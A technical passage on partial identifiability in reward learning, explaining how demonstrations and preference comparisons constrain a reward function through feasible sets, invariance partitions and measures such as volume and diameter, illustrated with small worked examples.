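# Measuring how far feedback pins down a reward function: ambiguity and the value of information in inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

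## What reward learning infers, and why feedback leaves the reward undetermined

Reward learning means inferring a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, from evidence about what somebody wants. The evidence may be demonstrations, in which a person performs a task, or comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two attempts. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reinforcement learning starts with a known reward, but in reward learning the reward is unknown and has to be inferred from behaviour or judgements. This unknown reward is called the target reward. Reward learning from demonstrated behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

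Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover a cost function by watching an optimal controller, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utility functions from observed choices. Ng and Russell (2000) brought the problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had two uses in mind, which the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes: modelling how humans and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward that makes it behave well. These uses have different requirements. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any reward that helps a program imitate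 is good enough if imitation is the only goal, but learning the demonstrator's preferences requires the right reward.

### Rewards, policies and regret

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted reward it collects on average:

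$$J(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair: $\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)$. Multiply each entry by the reward for that pair, add up, and the result is the return:

$$J(\pi; r) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle \eta^\pi, r\rangle.$$

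The first factor does not depend on the reward, and the return is linear in the reward. Much of the later mathematics relies on this. Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy used, $\max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; r) - J(\pi; r)$.

For example, an animal lives in two rooms, one cold and one warm, with two levers in each. The "stay" lever keeps it where it is, and the "cross" lever lets it into the other room. It earns a reward of 1 each time it pulls "stay" in the warm room and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 1/2$. The best policy is to cross when cold and stay when warm. Starting in the cold room, this policy visits (cold, cross) once, with weight 1, and then (warm, stay) at every later step, with total weight $1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 1$. Its return is therefore $1 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$. An animal that never leaves the cold room has a return of 0 and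 a regret of 1.

### Four models of how a reward produces feedback

To reason from feedback back to a reward, a learner needs a rule that runs the other way. That rule is the behavioural model. Most of the models in use refer to the optimal Q-function, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

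In the cold room, $Q^*$ is 0.5 for staying and 1 for crossing. In the warm room, it is 2 for staying and 0.5 for crossing.

**Optimal expert.** The demonstrator takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$, so that $J(\pi^E; r) = \max_\pi J(\pi; r)$.

**Boltzmann choice over Q-values.** The demonstrator makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

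The parameter $\beta > 0$ sets how reliable the choices are. With $\beta = 1$, the animal crosses from the cold room 62% of the time and stays in the warm one 82% of the time.

**Maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert.** The demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t (r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)))]$, where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the choice and $\alpha$ the weight of the bonus. The solution has the same exponential shape, with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$:

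$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\!\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

A Boltzmann chooser values the future as if it will make no mistakes after the present step, whereas an MCE expert accounts for its own later randomness. Under the MCE model with $\alpha = 1$, the animal crosses 59% of the time and stays warm 79% of the time, because the warm room is worth less to an animal that will sometimes leave it. Skalse and Abate defend the MCE model with the example of a person with limited attention, who may choose a slower direct train over a faster route because they could miss a connection.

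Economists use their own model, dynamic discrete choice, in which people choose perfectly but each option carries a random shock that only the chooser sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models predict identical behaviour when $\alpha = 1$ and the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with unit scale and mean zero, so no record of states and actions could tell them apart in that case.

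**Bradley-Terry comparison.** Here the person judges two trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, each a sequence of states and actions. If $G(\tau)$ is the discounted reward along a trajectory, then

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta G(\tau_1))}{\exp(\beta G(\tau_1)) + \exp(\beta G(\tau_2))}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a lead of one unit of return wins 73% of the time.

All four models are simplifications of people, and a mismatch between model and person causes errors of its own. We assume for now that the model is right, but even then the feedback does not determine the reward.

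### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose that the reward is the same number everywhere. Then every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal, and a constant reward "explains" any optimal expert whatever. Ng and Russell's own equations admit this solution. For rewards that depend only on the state, they wrote the optimality of a policy $\pi^*$ as a set of linear constraints, one for each action $a$:

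$$(P_{\pi^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi^*})^{-1} r \;\ge\; 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{\pi^*})^{-1} r$ lists the value of each state under the policy, so each constraint requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that $a$ leads to. Setting $r = 0$ satisfies the constraints for any $\pi^*$ (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed picking, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This yields a single answer by convention, since the demonstrations do not favour it.

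Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the constant reward gives the false impression that no reward is ever identifiable. An MCE expert with a constant reward would pull both levers equally often, so if the animal is such an expert, crossing 59% of the time rules out a constant reward.

Scaling is a milder case. Multiplying the reward by a positive number $c$ multiplies every return by $c$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. An optimal expert therefore behaves the same whether warmth is worth 1 or 100. A Boltzmann expert's behavior does depend on the scale, so a learner that knows $\beta$ can infer it. With doubled rewards, the animal would cross 73% of the time instead of 62%. If $\beta$ is also unknown, a careful animal (high $\beta$) with small rewards behaves just like a careless one (low $\beta$) with large rewards.

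Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, were studying how to speed up reinforcement learning with extra rewards along the way. The danger is that an agent finds a loop and circles it for the bonus. Their remedy was to give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay the agent for the discounted change in potential:

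$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel in pairs along any infinite trajectory, leaving only the starting state's potential, $\sum_t \gamma^t(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)) = -\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and its regret does not change.

In the two rooms, let $\Phi(\text{cold}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{warm}) = 2$. The last column shows the shaped reward plus 2, all divided by 3, which returns it to the range from 0 to 1.

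| Room and lever | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, stay | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| cold, cross | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| warm, stay | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| warm, cross | 0 | −2 | 0 |

As descriptions of what the animal likes, the first two rewards have little in common. Under the original it enjoys being warm, while under the shaped reward it enjoys entering the warm room, gets nothing from being there and hates to leave. Yet under both rewards the best policy is to cross and then stay, with a return of 1 from the cold room. The shaped Q-values are 0.5 and 1 in the cold room and 0 and −1.5 in the warm one. The gaps between levers are the same as before, so a Boltzmann animal would also behave the same way. Kang gives a short proof for the MCE expert that shows shaping shifts all the soft Q-values in a state by the same amount, which cancels between the numerator and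 denominator of the choice rule.

The difference can still reduce the learner's return. Suppose somebody swaps the wiring in the cold room, so that "stay" now opens the door and "cross" does nothing. A learner that has stored the shaped reward as a table of rooms and levers will pull "cross" forever, because the table assigns a reward of 1 to each pull. Its return under the original reward is 0, when it could have been 1.

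Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the MDP, scaling and shaping are the only changes to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In a known MDP, an optimal expert's behavior is also consistent with rewards that differ in other ways. For example, if the reward for leaving the warm room rises from 0 to 0.3, crossing and then staying is still best, though no combination of scaling and shaping produces that change.

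### What more data can settle

Part of a learner's uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. With twenty observed choices in the cold room, the estimate of the animal's crossing rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 62% from 59%. The standard error falls to half a point after ten thousand choices. Cao and colleagues note that simple counting recovers a randomised policy exactly in the limit, provided that every state keeps recurring.

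What remains after that is a different kind of ignorance. Cao and colleagues suppose that the learner knows an MCE expert's policy perfectly, along with $P$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and ask which rewards could have produced it. Their answer is that one can choose any function $v$ of the state at all, and exactly one reward then yields the observed policy with $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

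The last two terms are a shaping term with potential $-v$. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom in the reward. In the two-room example, the learner has to infer four numbers from two independent observed ones.

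Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the point to comparisons. If two rewards induce the same preferences over trajectories, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. This is called partial identifiability, which means that the feasible set (all rewards consistent with the feedback and the behavioural model) still has more than one member when data are unlimited. They add that this need not be a defect, since the remaining rewards may all lead to the same result in a given use.

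### Three actions and two tasks

An even smaller example can show when they do. There is one state, one step and three actions, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with unknown rewards $(r_1, r_2, r_3)$, each between 0 and 1. An optimal expert always plays $a_1$. Because there is only one step, the occupancy measure is just the list of probabilities with which a policy plays the three actions, and shaping adds the same number to all three rewards.

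The expert's behaviour shows only that $r_1$ is at least as large as $r_2$ and $r_3$. Watching the expert choose soup a thousand more times would add no information about the rewards.

What the learner has to do with this knowledge is the application, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe by the options open to the learner and the loss that each option would bring under each possible target reward. Here the loss is regret, and there are two tasks:

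- **Task A:** the learner faces the same choice as the expert, with all three actions available.
- **Task B:** $a_1$ is unavailable, and the learner must choose between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The soup has run out.

In task A the learner can copy the expert by playing $a_1$, which has zero regret under every reward that fits the expert's behavior, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In task B the regret is $\max(r_2, r_3)$ minus the reward of the chosen action, and the expert's behavior doesn't show how $a_2$ compares with $a_3$. Playing $a_2$ has zero regret if the target reward is $(1, 0.9, 0)$ but a regret of 0.9 if it is $(1, 0, 0.9)$, even though the expert would have behaved identically in both cases.

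The two tasks have the same feedback and the same feasible set. Any measure of ambiguity therefore has to capture both how much the learner still does not know about the target reward and whether that uncertainty matters for the task.

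## The feasible set: what each kind of feedback rules out

Feedback helps a learner by ruling out rewards. Lazzati and Metelli define a piece of feedback $f$ as any statement that translates into a constraint $r^\star \in \mathcal{R}_f$, where $r^\star$ is the target reward and $\mathcal{R}_f$ is the feasible set of $f$. Even an unusual statement counts, such as "this one action is worth 80% of that whole trajectory", whose feasible set is $\{r : r(s,a) = 0.8\,G(\tau)\}$. The target reward must satisfy every piece of feedback, so the feasible set for several pieces is the intersection $\bigcap_i \mathcal{R}_{f_i}$. Adding correct feedback can therefore only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

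The table gives the feasible sets for common kinds of feedback, assuming that $\beta = 1$ in the Bradley-Terry model and that the learner knows the expert's policy $\pi^E$ exactly.

| Feedback | Feasible set |
|---|---|
| Optimal expert | $\{r : J(\pi^E; r) = \max_\pi J(\pi; r)\}$ |
| $t$-suboptimal expert, who loses at most $t$ | $\{r : J(\pi^E; r) \ge \max_\pi J(\pi; r) - t\}$ |
| MCE expert with entropy weight $\alpha$ | $\{r : \pi^E \text{ maximises return plus } \alpha \text{ times entropy}\}$ |
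| Hard preference: $\tau_1$ is no better than $\tau_2$ | $\{r : G(\tau_1) \le G(\tau_2)\}$ |
| Bradley-Terry preference: $\tau_1$ wins with known probability $q$ | $\{r : G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}\}$ |

Lazzati and Metelli add comparisons of policies, as when a person watches two other drivers and judges which one drives better. The sets are the same as in the last two rows, with the expected return $J(\pi; r)$ in place of $G(\tau)$.

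In the three-action example, two hard preferences, for $a_1$ over $a_2$ and for $a_1$ over $a_3$, leave the same feasible set as an optimal expert who always plays $a_1$. If the expert may fall short of the optimal reward by up to $t = 0.1$, the reward $(0.5, 0.6, 0)$ becomes feasible, but $(0.5, 0.7, 0)$ does not. If a person picks $a_1$ over $a_2$ 60% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference $r_1 - r_2$ must be $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, while $r_3$ is unconstrained.

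### The optimal expert's set as a linear program

The first row of the table contains a maximum over all policies. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $k^n$ deterministic policies, so checking a reward against each one quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows, but linear programming avoids this enumeration.

Finding the best policy is a linear program. The unknowns are the entries of an occupancy measure $\eta$, and the objective is the return $\langle \eta, r\rangle$. The constraints set the discounted visits to each state equal to its starting probability $\mu_0$ plus the discounted flow into it.

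$$\sum_a \eta(s',a) = \mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad \eta \ge 0.$$

Every linear program has a dual, a second program that bounds the first. Here the dual gives each state a number $v(s)$ and minimises the starting value $\sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s)$, subject to

$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

No policy can earn more than the starting value of a $v$ that satisfies these constraints, and by strong duality the lowest such bound equals the best return. So the expert is optimal under $r$ exactly when some $v$ satisfies the constraints and has a starting value equal to the expert's own return:

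$$\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) = \langle \eta^E, r\rangle.$$

That makes $nk$ inequalities and one equation, all jointly linear in $r$ and $v$. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used these optimality conditions to estimate the feasible set from recorded trajectories. Trajectory comparisons fit into the same program because each hard preference adds one linear inequality.

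In the two rooms, take $v(\text{cold}) = 1$ and $v(\text{warm}) = 2$. All four constraints hold, and the starting value of 1 equals the return of crossing and then staying, which proves that the animal is optimal. Suppose instead that staying in the cold room gave a reward of 0.6. The constraint for that lever becomes $v(\text{cold}) \ge 0.6 + 0.5\,v(\text{cold})$, so $v(\text{cold})$ is at least 1.2. The animal's return is still 1, so the equation has no solution and the observed behaviour rules this reward out. The gap of 0.2 is the animal's regret, so for a $t$-suboptimal expert the equation relaxes to $\sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s) - \langle \eta^E, r\rangle \le t$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for imperfect demonstrators.

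A tolerance like $t$ is meaningful only if the reward has a fixed scale. With $t = 0.1$, the reward $(0, 0.1, 0.1)$ is feasible for an expert who always plays $a_1$, even though $a_1$ is the worst action, and shrinking any reward far enough makes it feasible too. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, but the constant reward is still feasible under this rule.

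The set also has a simple geometry. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in the same space, and the best policy is the point that lies farthest in that direction. The rewards under which $\eta^E$ lies farthest are

$$\{r : \langle \eta^E - \eta,\, r\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every occupancy measure } \eta\}.$$

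This set is a cone, known as the normal cone, because adding two of its members or multiplying one by a positive number gives another member. (In the three-action example, the limits of 0 and 1 on the rewards cut the cone off.) With three actions the polytope is a triangle, and an expert who always plays $a_1$ is at a corner. An expert who mixes $a_1$ and $a_2$ is on an edge. This mixture is optimal only if $r_1 = r_2 \ge r_3$, so the cone shrinks to a half-plane. If the expert plays all three actions, however rarely the last two, only constant rewards remain. A learner that assumes perfect optimality would therefore conclude from a single mistake that the expert values the mistaken action as much as the intended one.

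### Inequalities and equalities

One more step shows which part of the reward the optimal expert leaves open. Put the balance equation into the difference between the starting value and the expert's return, and the result is

$$\sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s) - \langle \eta^E, r\rangle = \sum_{s,a}\eta^E(s,a)\Big[v(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')\Big].$$

No bracket is negative, so the sum is zero only if the bracket is zero for every state-action pair that the expert visits. If the expert's behaviour is known in every state, the feasible rewards are therefore those of the form

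$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] + A(s,a),$$

where $A$ is zero for the actions that the expert takes and zero or negative for the rest. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) sets this form beside the ones for noisy experts, and the comparison is instructive. For the MCE expert, the formula of Cao and colleagues has the same first two terms but replaces the unknown $A(s,a)$ with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The Boltzmann expert's term is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s)}$. These terms are also never positive, but the learner can calculate them from the observed policy. For an optimal expert it knows only where $A$ is zero.

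A deterministic optimal expert leaves $n$ values of $V$ and $n(k-1)$ entries of $A$ free, for a total of $nk$, the number of entries in the reward. The inequalities restrict the set without lowering its dimension, so the cone is full-dimensional. The MCE expert's equations fix every entry of $A$ and leave one free value of $V$ per state. In the two-room example, the feasible set has four dimensions for the deterministic optimal expert and two for the MCE expert.

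With three actions and a single step there is no next state, so the MCE formula reduces to $r_i = \alpha \log \pi_i + V$. Suppose the expert has $\alpha = 1$ and chooses the three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Then $r_1 - r_2 = \log(5/3) \approx 0.51$ and $r_1 - r_3 = \log(5/2) \approx 0.92$, which determines the rewards up to a common shift. Since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the feasible set is a short line segment with $r_1$ between 0.92 and 1. Every reward on it puts $a_2$ ahead of $a_3$ by about 0.41. Unlike the perfect expert's behaviour, this expert's behaviour therefore determines the best action in task B, in which the soup has run out.

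An MCE expert reveals more about the reward than an optimal expert does, although it is less competent. Cao and colleagues point out that an optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state, and that this choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. Under $(1, 0.9, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0.9)$ the optimal expert behaves identically, while an MCE expert would play $a_2$ 40% of the time under the first and 16% under the second. The MCE expert is more informative because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward. An expert that made mistakes at a fixed rate, regardless of the reward lost, would reveal nothing about how good the other actions are.

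The choice of the free numbers $V$ strongly affects how the reward explains behaviour. Setting $V = 0$ everywhere gives $r = \alpha \log \pi$. In the two rooms with $\alpha = 1$, that reward is about −0.9 for staying cold, −0.5 for crossing to the warm room, −0.2 for staying warm and −1.6 for leaving it. It fits the animal's behaviour perfectly and explains every choice by the immediate reward alone. So an MCE expert's behaviour in one environment is always compatible with a demonstrator who has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a demonstrator.

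### When a source of feedback suffices for a use

Whether one free number per state is too many depends on what the learner wants to compute. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating feedback and use in the same way. A data source is a function $f$ from rewards to data, for instance from a reward to its MCE policy. An application is a function $g$ from rewards to the desired output, for instance the set of optimal policies. Each function sorts the rewards into classes, with two rewards in the same class if the function gives the same result for both. The authors call this the invariance partition. With unlimited data, the feasible set is the class of $f$ that contains the target reward. The source suffices for the application if

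$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2) \quad \text{for all } r_1, r_2,$$

in other words, if each class of $f$ lies inside a single class of $g$. The notation is $f \preceq g$, read as "$f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$".

In the three-action example, let $f$ return the set of best actions. This divides the rewards into seven classes: three with a single best action, three with a two-way tie and one with a three-way tie. Task A is to find the same set, so its classes are identical and the source suffices. The source does not suffice for Task B, which is to find the better of $a_2$ and $a_3$, because the class where only $a_1$ is best includes some rewards that make $a_2$ better and others that make $a_3$ better. For an MCE expert, each class is a line of rewards that differ only by a constant added to all three actions. Each line lies inside a single class of either task, so an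 MCE expert suffices for both.

The cones form a partition only under an assumption about ties. An expert who always plays $a_1$ might be indifferent between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the cones for the two actions overlap along $r_1 = r_2$. Skalse and colleagues therefore assume that an optimal expert plays every optimal action with positive probability, which means that an action the expert never takes must be worse. They concede that this is demanding. If the assumption is false, the learned reward ranks some good actions as inferior, but it never makes a bad action optimal. Without the assumption, every feasible set again contains the zero reward.

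The relation also compares two sources: if $f \preceq g$, then $f$ provides at least as much information about the reward as $g$. Anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as that object, so if the Q-function is too ambiguous for a purpose, every policy derived from it is too.

Skalse and colleagues apply the framework to rewards $r(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state, which adds another kind of ambiguity. If an action can lead to several states, raising the reward for reaching one and lowering it for another can leave the action's average reward unchanged. They call this $S'$-redistribution, and it is impossible with rewards $r(s,a)$. The table gives their results for unlimited data in one known environment, ignoring transitions that can never occur. The last column also draws on Skalse and Abate, who prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when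 they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

| Source | Changes it cannot detect | Fixes the optimal policies? | Fixes the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments | none | yes | yes |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | shaping with zero potential at every starting state | yes | yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories | shaping with equal potential at every starting state | yes | yes |
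| Boltzmann or MCE policy | any shaping, redistribution | yes | yes |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over full trajectories | shaping with equal potential at every starting state, scaling | yes | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | scaling, and in some environments much more | not always | not always |
| Optimal expert who plays every optimal action | any change that leaves the optimal actions the same | yes | no, unless there is one state with two actions |

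The ambiguity grows from each of the first four rows to the next. The order is only partial, however, because neither an MCE policy nor choices between lotteries are more informative than the other. The policy depends on the scale of the reward, which the choices don't reveal, but the choices can reveal a redistribution that leaves the policy unchanged. Together, the two sources therefore narrow the reward further than either does alone.

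This is mostly good news for someone who wants to learn a reward and then optimise it in the same environment. The optimal expert fails only in the last column, because a finite environment has finitely many possible sets of optimal actions but infinitely many rankings of policies, so some rankings must share a set. For some rewards, the expert's behaviour still determines the ranking. If the three-action expert plays both $a_1$ and $a_2$ and never $a_3$, then $r_1 = r_2 > r_3$, and the ranking of all policies follows.

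Surprisingly, noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than noiseless ones. Suppose that a person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If the person prefers the step with probability $p$, its reward is exactly $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Without noise, the person's answer reveals only whether the reward is positive. What else a learner can infer from noiseless answers depends on the environment. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives $1 + \gamma$, the person is indifferent between taking the first twice and the second once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. But if the only rewarded step leads to a state with zero reward forever, any positive reward for that step would produce the same answers.

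When outcomes are random, knowing only how they are ranked may not be enough to choose a policy. Suppose a safe action leads to an outcome worth 0.4, and a risky action leads to a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 1. The risky action is better because its average is 0.5. If the safe outcome were worth 0.6 instead, the safe action would be better, even though the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same.

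The advantage of noise depends on strong assumptions, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. The person has to answer each question often enough to reveal $p$, and their errors have to follow the Boltzmann form. Asking someone to compare one step with nothing is also rather artificial. The result for full trajectories avoids this last problem and is more useful in practice.

### New dynamics and new discount factors

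All these results assume that the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. Skalse and colleagues also consider what happens if the transition probabilities change. If a source cannot detect redistribution, which is true of every policy in the table, then for each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, the feasible set contains rewards with every possible average in the new environment. The proof uses two linear equations. One fixes the average of $r(s,a,\cdot)$ under the old probabilities, and the other sets its average under the new ones to an arbitrary number. They have a solution because two different probability distributions are always linearly independent.

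Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), illustrates this with a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves an agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for right, 3 for up-right and 1 for down-right. Each function gives the mirror-image moves to the left the same values with the sign reversed. Pressing "right" yields 1 on average under both functions, so we cannot infer from a policy learned on the slippery grid which of the two it was trained on. Without the slipperiness, pressing "right" yields 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

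This result does not apply to a reward $r(s,a)$, but shaping that has no effect on behavior in one setting can still change it in another, as the rewired levers showed. This can happen even when only the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can travel from $s_0$ to $s_2$ directly or through $s_1$, and shaping adds $0.9X$ to the reward for the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and subtracts $X$ from the reward for the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, so the choice of route reveals nothing about $X$. At 0.8 the detour gains $0.1X$, and a large enough $X$ reverses any preference between the routes.

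These theorems matter much less when the size of rewards is limited. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, then $X$ can't exceed 1 and the detour gains at most 0.1. Similarly, if the new environment redirects 1% of an action's probability to other states, the action's average reward changes by at most 0.01. The source still counts as formally insufficient, however small the possible damage.

### A verdict without degrees

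Lazzati and Metelli object to this feature of the framework. In their example, the feedback leaves two possible rewards for the three actions, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1-\Delta, 1, 0)$, and the learner wants the optimal policy. The feedback does not suffice, because the best action is $a_1$ under the first reward and $a_2$ under the second. But always playing $a_1$ loses nothing under the first reward and only $\Delta$ under the second. This loss is negligible if $\Delta = 0.01$, whereas at $\Delta = 1$ the learner could lose all the available reward. The criterion does not distinguish between the two cases.

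Adding a single reward to a feasible set can therefore change the criterion's answer from yes to no, even when the extra reward causes no loss. At $\Delta = 0$ the two rewards are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. Action $a_1$ is optimal under both, but their sets of optimal actions differ, so the answer is no if the learner wants to identify that set. The criterion requires the rewards to agree on the output, whereas a learner who has to act needs only one choice that does well under all of them.

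Lazzati and Metelli also object that, in practice, it is difficult to check whether one class lies inside another except for simple feedback and simple applications. The framework is still the right tool for proving that ambiguity is harmless, as it does for MCE experts in a fixed environment. When the ambiguity is not harmless, the learner still has to find out how far apart the remaining rewards are and how much harm a wrong choice among them could do.

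## Measuring the size of the feasible set: volume, diameter and behavioural distance

One way to quantify the remaining ambiguity is to measure the size of the feasible set, usually its volume or diameter. A large set means that the learner still knows little about the target reward, and feedback that shrinks the set is informative.

Volume suits linear rewards, $r_w(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists $d$ features of an action in a state and $w$ holds one weight for each feature. An optimal demonstration or a hard preference then becomes one or more linear inequalities $w \cdot \delta \ge 0$, where $\delta$ is the difference in discounted features between the preferred behaviour and an alternative. The inequalities do not restrict the length of $w$, so the usual convention keeps $w$ inside the unit ball and takes the share of the ball that is still feasible:

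$$\text{volume} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{w : \|w\|_2 \le 1,\ w\cdot\delta \ge 0 \text{ for every } \delta\}}{\mathrm{vol}\{w : \|w\|_2 \le 1\}}.$$

A learner can estimate the volume of the feasible set by drawing random weights from the ball and counting how many satisfy every inequality. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare kinds of feedback.

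The diameter of a set $\mathcal{F}$ is the largest distance between two of its members, $\mathrm{diam}(\mathcal{F}) = \sup\{d(r, r') : r, r' \in \mathcal{F}\}$, and it depends on the choice of distance $d$. The max norm takes the largest gap in any single entry of the two rewards, and the Euclidean norm takes the root of the summed squared gaps. (The radius, which is the distance from the most central reward to the farthest feasible one, always lies between half the diameter and the full diameter.)

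In the three-action example, the possible rewards fill a cube of volume 1. The expert always plays $a_1$, so for a given $r_1$ the other two rewards can each be anything from 0 to $r_1$, and the feasible volume is $\int_0^1 r_1^2\, dr_1 = 1/3$. Suppose the learner can find out one more fact. Learning that $r_1$ is at least 0.9 would reduce the volume to $\int_{0.9}^1 r_1^2\, dr_1 \approx 0.090$, while learning that $a_2$ is at least as good as $a_3$ would halve it to $1/6$.

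| What the learner knows | Share of the cube | Share of the unit ball | Max-norm diameter (cube) | Euclidean diameter (cube) | Settles task B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert always plays $a_1$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 1.73 | no |
| The same, and $r_1 \ge 0.9$ | 0.090 | 0.007 | 1 | 1.42 | no |
| The same, and $r_2 \ge r_3$ | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 | 1.73 | yes |

Judged by volume, the fact about the soup is clearly more valuable. But in task B the soup has run out, and only the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ is useful. The Euclidean diameter also ranks the two facts in the wrong order, and neither fact changes the max-norm diameter. After the demonstration, the two feasible rewards farthest apart are $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Under each of them all policies are equally good, so the diameter measures a disagreement that could never affect a decision.

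### What raw size counts

One problem with volume is that it depends on the bounds, as the table shows. Learning that $r_1 \ge 0.9$ leaves 9% of the cube but only 0.7% of the ball, because little of a ball's volume lies near its pole. Nothing about the person or the task favours one shape over the other.

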